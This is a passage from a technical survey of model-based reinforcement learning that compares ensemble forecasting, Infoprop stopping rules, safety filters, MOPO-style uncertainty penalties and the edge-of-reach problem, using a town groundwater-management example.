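The usual forecasting method comes from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained five neural networks on resampled versions of the same data. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state. The distribution's variance represents randomness in the world, while differences among the networks' means reflect a lack of data. To forecast a plan, the agent makes 20 copies of the present state and moves each copy forward by drawing from one network's distribution. In the version that later work mostly adopted, the agent picks each copy's network at random at every step.

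This adds the networks' ignorance to the world's randomness. If network $e$ predicts mean $\mu^e$ and variance $\Sigma^e$, the variance of one forecast step is

$$\operatorname{mean}_e \Sigma^e + \operatorname{var}_e\, \mu^e$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the water table in the groundwater example moves randomly by 0.03 metres a month (one standard deviation) and the networks' mean predictions differ by 0.06 metres. Each forecast step then has a standard deviation of 0.067 metres. After 100 months, the standard deviation is 0.3 metres for the real water table but 0.67 metres for the forecasts.

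Chua and colleagues also describe a version in which each copy keeps the same network throughout. The forecasts can then spread even further, because a network's error may be in the same direction every month. With the numbers above and constant errors, the networks' forecasts would differ by 6 metres after 100 months. But the agent can tell how much of the spread comes from differences between networks, which it cannot do when every forecast combines several networks. The grid that scores each world model's forecast with each value model therefore needs this version.

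In tests by Chua and colleagues, the choice of forecasting method affected performance much less than the choice of world model. Their planner averaged the reward over all the copies, so outcomes that were too good and outcomes that were too bad could partly cancel out. This is less likely in a disagreement check, because the value models may disagree about extreme outcomes of either kind.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the excess spread in a simple random walk. A point starts at zero and takes 100 steps along a line, each a random action plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The researchers simulated 1,000 walks, trained an ensemble of five networks, and made 1,000 forecasts using a randomly chosen network at each step. The forecasts soon spread much more widely than the real walks. With Infoprop, the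 paper's own method, the same ensemble's forecasts spread only slightly more than the real walks. The networks had just two hidden neurons each and made only four passes through the data, so they may have disagreed more than a well-trained ensemble would, and the experiment gives little evidence of how large the effect usually is.

### How the excess could inflate disagreement

None of these experiments used several value models, so the effect on value disagreement is an inference. Suppose that under "pump as now" the water table stays on average 1 metre above the aquifer model's limit, and that the model deducts 15 points whenever the water table falls below that limit. With the real spread of 0.3 metres, the chance of being below the limit in month 100 is about 1 in 2,300. With the forecast spread of 0.67 metres, it is about 7%. The wider spread raises the average gap between the two value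 models in that month from 0.006 points to about 1, enough to set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.5.

The effect is likely to be worse for learned value models, which extrapolate differently from one another in the unusual states that the excess spread adds. Because of the inflated reading, the manager would also ask the townspeople about a shortage that ordinary pumping is very unlikely to cause, when only more measurements would help.

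### How Infoprop makes a forecast

Infoprop treats each network's prediction as a noisy observation of the true one. It assumes that, in the region the data cover well, the networks' errors average out and the networks do not underestimate the world's randomness. Each forecast step has four parts.

First, Infoprop combines the predictions of the $E$ networks into one distribution with variance $\bar\Sigma$ and mean $\bar\mu$:

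$$\bar\Sigma = \Big(\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} (\Sigma^e)^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\,\Big(\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} (\Sigma^e)^{-1}\mu^e\Big)$$

Networks that predict less noise get more weight in the mean. If all five predict a variance of 0.0009, the combined variance is also 0.0009, because using more networks does not make rainfall less random.

Infoprop then estimates the remaining ignorance from the distances between the networks' means and the combined mean:

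$$\Sigma^\Delta = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} (\mu^e - \bar\mu)(\mu^e - \bar\mu)^\top$$

For a single quantity such as depth, this is the average squared distance.

Next, it draws a sample $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen network, as in the usual method, and removes the part of the deviation that probably comes from ignorance. The correction is a Kalman update, a standard way of recovering a signal from a noisy measurement:

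$$K = \bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta)^{-1}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\Sigma = (I - K)\,\bar\Sigma$$

$K$ is the share of the total variance that comes from the world's own randomness, and $I$ is the identity matrix (1 for a single quantity). Infoprop draws the next state from a normal distribution with mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\Sigma$. In the water example, $\bar\Sigma$ is 0.0009 and $\Sigma^\Delta$ is 0.0036, so $K = 0.2$. If a sample is 10 centimetres above the combined mean, $\tilde\mu$ is 2 centimetres above it, and $\tilde\Sigma$ is 0.00072. Over many samples, the variance of the next state is $0.2^2 \times 0.0045 + 0.00072 = 0.0009$, which equals $\bar\Sigma$ and so contains no excess variance.

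Drawing directly from the combined distribution would also remove the excess, but it would not tell the agent how far to trust the result. For this, Infoprop computes the information lost in the step, which is the entropy of the corrected distribution in bits:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big((2\pi e)^n\, |\tilde\Sigma|\big) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log_2 \Delta z_k$$

Here $e$ is Euler's number, $n$ is the number of quantities in the state, $|\tilde\Sigma|$ is the determinant of $\tilde\Sigma$ (the variance, if there is only one quantity), and $\Delta z_k$ is the precision to which the agent rounds quantity $k$. The formula is an approximation that works when the remaining uncertainty is wide compared with the rounding. In the example, rounding depth to the nearest centimetre gives a loss of 3.5 bits. The loss would be 2.0 bits if the networks differed by only 0.01 metres.

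Once the networks' disagreement exceeds the world's randomness, the loss hardly rises. $\tilde\Sigma$ can never exceed $\bar\Sigma$, so the loss in this example stays below about 3.6 bits even if the networks differ by 6 metres. The measure can therefore identify a doubtful step without showing how bad it is. It also depends on the networks' estimates of randomness, which, as Chua and colleagues warn, can take arbitrary values in unfamiliar situations.

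### When to stop

Infoprop ends a forecast if one step loses too much information or if the total loss gets too high:

$$H_t > \kappa_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_t > \kappa_2$$

The limit $\kappa_1$ keeps the forecast inside the region where the networks predict well, and $\kappa_2$ limits how much small losses can add up over the forecast. After each round of training, Frauenknecht and colleagues compute the one-step loss for every transition in the training data. They set $\kappa_1$ at the 99th percentile of these losses and $\kappa_2$ at 100 times the 1st percentile. Each quantity in the state has its own pair of limits, and the forecast ends when any limit is exceeded.

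If the 1st percentile is 0.5 bits, the budget is 50 bits, and a plan that loses 2 bits per step can run for 25 steps. The limit on single steps also stops some ordinary forecasts, since 1% of the training data exceed it by definition. If those cases were spread randomly, only 37% of 100-step forecasts through familiar states would reach the end. These cases are more likely to cluster in rarely visited states, but an early stop alone does not show that a plan is unusual.

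The limit on single steps came first. An earlier method, MBPO, lengthened the agent's forecasts on a fixed schedule during training, as if the world model improved equally everywhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) replaced the schedule with MACURA, which stops a forecast where the networks disagree too much. Two later methods also compare the uncertainty at each step with a limit. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes any fixed cap on length and sets the limit no higher than the largest uncertainty in the training data. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets the limit to the uncertainty measured at a chosen forecast horizon towards the end of a warm-up period.

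A limit on single steps cannot catch an error that builds up gradually, like the one Berger and colleagues found in Dreamer forecasts from familiar starts. A budget across steps would eventually end such a forecast, but it is not yet known whether Infoprop would work on Dreamer-type models. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026), an overview of this line of research, leaves that adaptation for future work.

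### Benchmark results

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on simulated robots, with five random seeds per experiment. The agents learned from a mixture of real experience and forecasts. For a one-legged hopping robot, the researchers trained a world model on 120,000 steps of experience and compared its 20-step forecasts with real data. Infoprop's forecasts matched the real distribution much better than forecasts that used a random ensemble member at each step. The comparison used no stopping rule, so it is the most direct test of the correction.

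With their usual settings, MBPO ran forecasts for 11 steps, MACURA for at most 10, and Infoprop for up to 100. When the researchers allowed all three up to 100 steps, MBPO's forecasts spread very widely. MACURA's were better at first but also became unreliable over long horizons, while Infoprop's stayed close to the real data.

These comparisons show that the forecasts as a group have about the right distribution, but not that the forecast for a particular plan is correct, which matters more for a plan check. A world model whose forecasts drifted back to familiar states could also do well in these comparisons.

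Infoprop agents learned at least as well as MACURA agents on the four main tasks and substantially better than MBPO agents. Their average forecasts were much longer on three of the tasks but became shorter during training on the fourth, a four-legged robot, probably because the world model had overfitted its early data. On a humanoid robot, learning became unstable even though the forecasts still matched the real data. On the hopping robot, the strictest limit on single steps produced the best data but unstable learning, and the loosest limit gave steadier learning than the standard one. The researchers suspect that the networks estimating long-run reward overfitted the forecasts. An agent would have this problem if it learned long-run value estimates from forecasts, but not if it used them only to check plans.

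### A real robot and safer exploration

The 2026 overview describes later uses of Infoprop. *Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) reports one of them, in which a small self-balancing robot called the Mini Wheelbot learned to race around a track. A person provided the first minute of data by steering the robot with a joystick through an existing controller. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes and reached its best performance after 11 minutes of real experience, averaging 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the existing controller. It also learned to slip deliberately in fast corners, which would be hard to reproduce in a hand-built simulator.

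This shows that the method can work on a fast, unstable machine. But the experiment was a single training run with no other forecasting method for comparison, and the existing controller was not designed for racing, so we can't tell how much Infoprop contributed.

The overview also reports that a safety filter cut failures by two orders of magnitude compared with constrained methods, which try to keep the expected number of failures within a budget. This result comes from *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, Dyna-SAuR, learns a filter that replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the forecast away from both failures and poorly known states. In tests on a simulated cart with a pole and on a two-legged walker, with ten seeds each, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than a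 constrained method, an earlier learned filter, and Infoprop without a filter. On the cart task, no seed had more than one failure. However, Infoprop without a filter earned more reward on both tasks, and the filter doesn't strictly guarantee safety.

### The part of the plan left unchecked

Stopping a forecast when it spreads too widely removes disagreement about states that the agent cannot forecast well, and keeps disagreement about states it forecasts well, such as the lava in Lavaland. However, the plan check then does not cover the plan's later consequences, which still happen.

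In the three-year groundwater example, suppose the town has data only for normal water tables, so the forecast for "pump more" stops after the first year. Both value models give that year 20 points, so the check finds no disagreement. Over that year, "pump more" beats "pump as now" by 20 to 10 at any penalty weight. If the manager compares this 20 with the three-year total of 30 for "pump as now", "pump more" loses, but only because its forecast is shorter. If yearly scores were negative, the plan with the shorter forecast would have the advantage. The manager therefore needs a rule for scoring the two missing years.

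**Treating the rest as unsafe.** Dyna-SAuR does this when a forecast leaves the well-known region. The filter earns 1 point for each step inside the region and away from failure, and leaving ends the forecast with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 points at $\gamma = 0.99$. The resulting long-run score $Q$ gives a lower bound on the expected time $T$ until the forecast fails or leaves the region:

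$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1 - Q\,(1-\gamma)}{2}\right)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a score of 0 means an expected time of at least 69 steps.

A plan check can do the equivalent by giving each missing year the lowest score that any value model could give. If that is −20, "pump more" gets $20 - 20 - 20 = -20$ and loses to "pump as now" at any penalty weight. This works only if the scores have a lower limit. An agent that stays in the region it knows well also expands that region slowly, which Eisele and colleagues name as a limitation on the walker task.

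**Using a long-run value estimate.** Dyna-SAuR does not count a forecast as a failure when it exhausts the budget for accumulated loss. A long enough forecast of almost any plan would do that, however safe the plan was. The filter instead relies on a learned estimate of what follows. In a plan check, each value model $k$ would need its own estimate $W_k$ of the total after the last forecast state $s_T$:

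$$G_k(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, V_k(s_t) + \gamma^{T}\, W_k(s_T)$$

If all the value models shared one estimate for the missing years, it would add the same number to every total and hide any later disagreement. Separate estimates can hide it too if the agent learned them only from years with normal water tables. Errors in such estimates also affect MOPO, a method that penalises uncertain forecasts.

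*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes UPSi, a filter that accepts an action only if it can find a complete plan that begins with it. Every forecast state in the plan must be safe and inside the well-known region, and the plan must end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. If UPSi finds no such plan, it looks for the closest action that has one, and if that fails too, a backup controller takes over. UPSi measures certainty with $K$ instead of the information loss, so its measure keeps falling towards zero as the networks' disagreement grows.

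The full UPSi method comes with a proof that, under assumptions about the world model, its predicted ranges contain every state the system could reach. The practical tests used simplifications that gave up the formal guarantees. UPSi still broke fewer safety constraints than an earlier ensemble-based filter on three simulated tasks, with clearer gains on the two tasks that involved a drone and a cart with a pole.

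When value models disagree, this approach can lead to a better plan. Suppose the water table would still be above the aquifer model's limit after one year of heavier pumping, and would stay there if pumping then returned to the present rate. The manager could pump more for one year and then return to that rate. Both value models would give this plan $20 + 10 + 10 = 40$ points, more than they give "pump as now". Nothing important remains unchecked, because the plan ends in a state that the manager knows how to maintain and that both value models score alike. This approach can't work for a plan with no safe stopping point, such as a permanent sale of the town's water rights.

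## MOPO: penalising uncertain forecasts, and two tests in which that failed

Infoprop cuts an uncertain forecast short, whereas an older and more common approach keeps the forecast and lowers the plan's score. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) introduced the form of penalty that most planners of this kind now use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the generic formula, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies it to real robots.

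Yu and colleagues designed MOPO for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience and cannot try anything out until training is over. Unlike an agent that acts while it learns, it cannot find out during training that a forecast was too optimistic, so it may settle on behaviour that looks good only because its world model is wrong.

### The penalty and its guarantee

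MOPO gives the agent a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the world model is about the result of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns a policy inside the world model, using $\tilde r$ in place of $r$.

The justification starts from an exact formula for how much a world model overrates a policy. At each step of a forecast, the model predicts one distribution of next states, $\hat T(s,a)$, while the real world would produce another, $T(s,a)$. If $V(s')$ is the policy's true long-run value from state $s'$, the step adds a valuation error of

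$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The discounted sum of these errors along the forecast, multiplied by $\gamma$, is exactly the predicted return minus the true one.

The agent cannot compute $G$, because it knows neither $T$ nor $V$. Yu and colleagues therefore use the upper bound $|G| \le c\, d(\hat T, T)$, where $d$ is a distance between the two distributions and $c$ depends on how widely values can vary. If $u$ is never smaller than $d$, and $\lambda = \gamma c$, a policy's penalised score never exceeds its true return.

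This leads to a guarantee for the learned policy $\hat\pi$. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for a policy's true return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for the discounted total of $u$ along its forecasts. The world model may underrate any policy $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty takes off the same amount again. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest penalised score,

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_{\pi}\big[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

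The policy that collected the data should have a small $\epsilon_u$, because the world model was trained on that data. MOPO should therefore do about as well as that policy, or better. Yu and colleagues add that if the model's predictions are perfect and $u = 0$ everywhere, the agent finds the best possible policy.

The bound is loose, which reviewers mentioned as a weakness, according to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020). With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $c$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 99. If the world model misplaced 1% of the probability, the agent would lose 0.99 points per step, nearly the largest reward it could earn.

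In practice, Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ by trial. For $u$ they used the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an ensemble, and they acknowledge that this estimate comes with no guarantee. It measures the noise that the networks predict, whereas many later versions of the penalty measure how much the networks disagree with each other.

### Early results, and a method that halts

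Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets of simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO had the highest average score on six. It beat MBPO, the method it modifies, on 11, in one case by 63.3 to 9.7. It did less well on datasets collected by a single mediocre policy, probably because they contained too little variety for the world model to learn from.

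Another experiment is more relevant to checking plans. The researchers took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and replaced the rewards with rewards for jumping. The best recorded run earned 1,809 points under the new rewards, and MOPO's policy earned 4,017. A world model can therefore help an agent pursue a goal that nobody had in mind when collecting the data.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published at about the same time, describes a stricter method. It trains four networks and compares their predictions of the next state. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the forecast moves to an artificial state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a large negative reward at every later step. MOPO only penalises each risky step, so its agent can take a few and then return to familiar states.

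MOReL also has a guaranteed bound on how much worse its policy can be than the best policy. With plenty of data and an accurate model of the familiar region, this bound is proportional to the average of $\gamma^{T}$, where $T$ is the step at which the best policy would first enter unfamiliar territory. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^{T}$ is 0.90 if that happens at step 10 and 0.007 at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

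In the MOReL paper's own tests, MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 datasets. It averaged 64.4 on D4RL, compared with 36.6 for MOPO, but the two figures came from different versions of the datasets, and MOReL's version contained better data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports an average of 70.3 for MOPO on the newer version. The early gap is therefore poor evidence that halting works better than a penalty.

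### What the penalty measures

Neither method compares value models, and both guarantees assume a single known reward function. Yu and colleagues would extend their guarantee to a learned reward function by treating the reward as another quantity to predict.

An agent with several value models could subtract MOPO's penalty from every total, but this would not change the spread between the totals. In the three-year groundwater example, a penalty of 10 points would lower the two totals for "pump more" from 60 and 20 to 50 and 10, leaving the standard deviation at 20. With a perfect world model, the penalty would be zero and the value models would disagree just as much. A cautious planner therefore needs a separate term for value disagreement, as in the planners UBP2 and Sim-OPRL.

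The exact error $G$ depends on the value model. In the example, the supply model does not include the depth of the water table, so a wrong forecast of the depth does not affect its score. The same mistake could change the aquifer model's score by 15 points. In principle, each value model should have its own penalty, but MOPO replaces $G$ with a general measure of prediction error that is the same for every value model.

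The penalty tracks prediction error fairly well. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested six versions on the forecasts that matter most, those from policies trained without a penalty whose predicted returns most exceeded their real returns. They replayed each forecast step in the simulator to find its true error. The best version was an ensemble standard deviation that combines predicted noise with disagreement. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.61 for a simulated cheetah and 0.79 for a hopping robot. MOPO's original version reached 0.58 and 0.73, while two others were close to zero on the cheetah.

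They also checked how well each version picked out the worst tenth of forecast steps. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a bad step than for an ordinary one 90% of the time. It was less good at recognising steps far from the training data (79%), partly because a world model can still be accurate there.

Better penalties also allowed longer forecasts. With the ensemble standard deviation, 20-step forecasts and an automatically adjusted $\lambda$, the average score was 43% higher than MOPO's. When the researchers searched for the best settings for each dataset, the chosen $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08. The penalties had different scales, but the range still shows that a $\lambda$ chosen for one task is of little use in choosing one for another.

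### Failure with a perfect world model

If the penalty works by protecting the agent from forecast errors, an agent with a perfect world model should do at least as well without it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned world model with the true simulator and keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods became zero.

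Sims and colleagues compared their own method, RAVL, with published scores of MOBILE, the strongest penalty method at the time. The table averages the results over three datasets for each robot.

| Method and robot | Learned world model | True world model |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE, cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| MOBILE, hopping robot | 107.7 | 31.6 |
| MOBILE, two-legged walker | 97.6 | 7.6 |
| RAVL, cheetah | 85.2 | 87.7 |
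| RAVL, hopping robot | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| RAVL, two-legged walker | 94.9 | 97.0 |

MOBILE's average score over all nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Its score dropped below 20 on five of them and stayed about the same on two, both for the cheetah.

The cause is the way these agents learn from short forecasts. Episodes on the benchmark last up to 1,000 steps, but MOPO's forecasts ran for one or five. Each began in a recorded state. To account for everything after the cut-off, the agent learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of all future reward, and updates it after each forecast step:

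$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The update corrects the estimate for state $s$ using the estimate for the next state, $s'$. The last state of a forecast appears only as $s'$, so the forecast doesn't correct the estimate for that state. This is usually harmless, because another forecast passes through the same state at an earlier step. But some states are so far from all the recorded ones that the agent can reach them only at the last step. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The agent uses its estimates for these states in every update for a step that leads to them, but it never corrects those estimates.

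An error in the value estimate for an edge-of-reach state spreads backwards along the forecast. In a five-step forecast with $\gamma = 0.99$, 96% of the error reaches the estimate for the state four steps earlier. The policy also tends to choose actions with high estimates, so it leads the agent towards the edge-of-reach states whose values are most overestimated, and further updates then spread the overestimate.

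The same thing could happen to the groundwater manager. Suppose the records contain only years that began with a normal water table, and the agent forecasts one year at a time. Heavier pumping then leads to a low water table, and no forecast starts from there. Under the aquifer model, the first year is worth 20 points and the next two add up to zero. If the agent's untrained estimate for those two years happens to be 50, the agent values "pump more" at 70 instead of 20, and prefers it to "pump as now" at 30. It would make this mistake even if the one-year forecast were exactly right and MOPO's penalty were zero.

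Sims and colleagues give several pieces of evidence for their explanation. In training with a learned world model but no penalty, the value estimates rose above $10^{10}$. Forecast errors could explain this only if the model predicted rewards of around $10^8$ per step, but the predicted rewards were below 10. On the walker dataset, rewards averaged 3.96 in both the model and the simulator.

The researchers also built a simple task in which a point moves around a plane. Episodes lasted 30 steps and forecasts lasted 10. Although the agent had the true rules of movement, it ended up ignoring the reward and heading for an arbitrary distant spot. It learned the task when the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

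### Measuring uncertainty about value estimates

RAVL, the remedy of Sims and colleagues, removes the penalty on the world model and trains an ensemble of value estimates instead, usually ten. Each update uses the lowest of them:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \min_{i}\, Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

Estimates that no update has corrected tend to differ, so their minimum is especially low at edge-of-reach states. In the simple task, the estimates differed clearly more at those states than elsewhere. On the nine benchmark datasets, RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned world model and 96.0 with the true one. The researchers readjusted one of RAVL's settings for the true model, which gave it some advantage over MOBILE, whose penalty weight had no effect, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 57 points.

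Sims and colleagues suggest that penalties on the world model worked so well for years because they accidentally discouraged edge-of-reach states. Uncertain forecasts and edge-of-reach states both tend to occur far from the data. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty correlated with the spread of RAVL's value estimates at 0.27 to 0.49. This relationship is moderate and depends on the world model being imperfect.

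The result is consistent with MOPO's guarantee, which assumes an agent that fully optimises its behaviour in the penalised world model. Training on forecasts of a few steps does not achieve this. The result also does not show that forecast errors are unimportant. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's world models are very accurate over short forecasts, and on tasks with camera images they got better results by keeping a penalty on the world model alongside RAVL's penalty.

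Longer forecasts can also reduce the problem, because they give less weight to the estimate at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256. But longer forecasts also contain more error from the world model. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tested long forecasts. Its agent, NEUBAY, uses 100 world models and applies no penalty for uncertainty. On most tasks, its longest forecasts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. It averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL datasets for the cheetah, hopper and walker. Each forecast ended when its uncertainty passed a limit, set at the highest uncertainty in the training data. When the researchers lowered that limit to the 90th percentile, the average fell to 22.5, usually because the agent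 overestimated values. A strict limit on uncertainty can therefore do harm if the agent relies on a poor estimate of what happens after the forecast ends.

Adding a penalty to the same agent made little difference to the average score at low weights and reduced it to 57.4 at the highest weight. But the effect varied widely, and on one dataset for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

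A planner that scores a complete forecast directly has no edge-of-reach states. A plan check that adds a long-run estimate $W_k$ for each value model can have them. The estimates are untrained at those states, so they could differ even if the value models agree about everything, and the agent would then mistake missing data for value disagreement. RAVL's ensemble, like the critics in ELVIS, does not measure value disagreement either.

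To distinguish value disagreement from too little training, the agent could train several long-run estimates for each value model. Suppose two estimates for the supply model give a state 0 and 40, and two for the aquifer model also give it 0 and 40. Both averages are 20, so the spread suggests too little training and not value disagreement. If the estimates were 38 and 42 for the supply model and −2 and 2 for the aquifer model, the averages of 40 and 0 would point to value disagreement.

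### A navigation robot with limited sight

The benchmarks for MOPO reward a robot for moving well. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a penalty on forecast uncertainty also prevents a specific kind of harm. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed them with a 32-beam lidar, which measured distances up to 5 metres. The robot could not observe how the obstacles were moving. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal or hit something, or after 200 steps.

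At each step, the planner forecast 50 random sequences of ten actions and carried out the first action of the one with the lowest cost. The cost was essentially the final distance from the goal plus $\lambda$ times a risk term. Wang kept the planner and world model the same and compared four risk terms:

- Forecast uncertainty was the average disagreement among predictions along the path.
- The collision predictor was a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether it had ended in a collision.
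- The lidar term used the shortest distance between the forecast path and any obstacle.
- The time term used the number of steps before that distance fell below 0.4 metres.

Each setting faced the same 200 episodes, and the table gives the share that ended in a collision.

| Penalty weight | Forecast uncertainty | Collision predictor | Lidar distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
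| $\lambda = 1$ | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

Penalising forecast uncertainty did not make the robot safer, and may have made it less safe. The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%, a difference of 16 collisions in 200 episodes. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Using the same episodes for both settings should make the comparison more precise, but Wang reports a significance test only for the gap between forecast uncertainty and the collision predictor at $\lambda = 5$. That gap was very unlikely to be due to chance.

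Wang's explanation is that the robot's forecast uncertainty was a poor measure of collision risk. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between forecast uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, which were fairly predictable once the robot had seen them. The networks disagreed more in open areas with little training data, although there was nothing to hit there. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of safe open space and into narrow gaps, where it could predict its path well.

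This does not conflict with the finding of Lu and colleagues that uncertainty tracks forecast error. They compared uncertainty with the error itself, and the better versions of the measure rated a bad forecast step as more uncertain than an ordinary one about 90% of the time. Wang compared it with collisions, and it rated a collision state as more uncertain than a safe one only 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The tasks were different, but a robot's path can also be forecast with certainty and still end in a collision.

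The alternatives had an important advantage because they contained information about what counts as harm. The lidar term ranked collision states perfectly, as expected when a collision is defined by distance. It also used the obstacles' measured positions, held fixed during the forecast, so it did not depend on the world model to predict them. The comparison shows how much such information helps, and a designer who can measure the danger directly should do so.

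The collision predictor's result is harder to interpret. Wang lists the predictor's inputs as the robot's position, direction and speeds, plus the action. Obstacles were in new random places in each episode, so it is unclear how a network with only these inputs could rank collision states correctly 97% of the time. The fall to 14% needs replication before anyone relies on it. Collision rates also don't show how often the robot reached its goal, and Wang warns that too large a weight can prevent it from doing so.

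Wang limits the claim to tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and a small change in action can cause a sudden large loss. Wang says that penalties on forecast uncertainty work better when the agent observes everything and losses change smoothly. Many of the decisions for which people want a cautious agent are of the first kind. For example, a town cannot observe its whole aquifer, and its wells can fail abruptly.

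### Validating a warning signal against outcomes

Wang recommends testing any warning signal on labelled outcomes before a planner uses it. The designer collects cases that were not used to build the signal, records their outcomes, and checks whether high readings went with bad outcomes. Wang rejects a signal if its correlation with the outcome is below 0.3 or if it ranks a bad case above a good one less than 65% of the time. Forecast uncertainty would have failed both tests in the navigation task. A signal that passes should get the smallest $\lambda$ that makes the agent safe enough, and the designer should keep checking it against new outcomes during use. The cut-offs are rules of thumb, and a rare but disastrous outcome may need stricter ones.

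The test cases should include plans that the planner itself has chosen, because a search can find the plans for which the signal is wrong. Lu and colleagues found this effect for the cheetah, where the rank correlation between their best penalty and the true forecast error was 0.82 on data from other policies but 0.61 on forecasts from policies that exploited the world model's mistakes. For the hopping robot, the correlation was 0.79 in both cases.

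Forecast uncertainty and value disagreement need different tests. The groundwater manager can test forecast uncertainty by waiting a year and measuring the water table, but that measurement would not show whether the supply model or the aquifer model is closer to what the townspeople want. To test value disagreement, the manager would have to ask the townspeople to rate forecast outcomes, then check whether the value models' average score was further from those ratings when disagreement was high. The sample should include outcomes on which the value models agree, because only these can reveal mistakes that all the models share.

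## UBP2 and Sim-OPRL: separate uncertainty for values and for forecasts

MOPO penalises only forecast uncertainty. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and Sim-OPRL, the system in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024), also measure value disagreement, using the same forecasts. Each system trains several reward models, which act as candidate value models, and several world models. UBP2 raises a plan's score when its models disagree about the plan, because carrying it out is a chance to learn. Sim-OPRL lowers the score for disagreement when it decides how to behave, but looks for disagreement about rewards when it decides what to ask a person.

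The reward models in both systems learn from comparisons. A person looks at two stretches of behaviour, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and picks the better one. A reward model that gives them totals of $R(\tau_1)$ and $R(\tau_2)$ predicts that the person will pick $\tau_1$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)}}$$

A one-point lead gives a probability of 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the answers. In the experiments, the answers came from a program that knew the true reward function, so neither system has been tested with real people.

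### How UBP2 scores a plan

UBP2 controls a simulated robot arm and starts with no data. It searches for plans in the same way as Bista's program, drawing 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions in each of six rounds. The score of a sequence is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\mu_r + \lambda_r \sigma_r + \lambda_d \sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H \big(\mu_q + \lambda_q \sigma_q\big)$$

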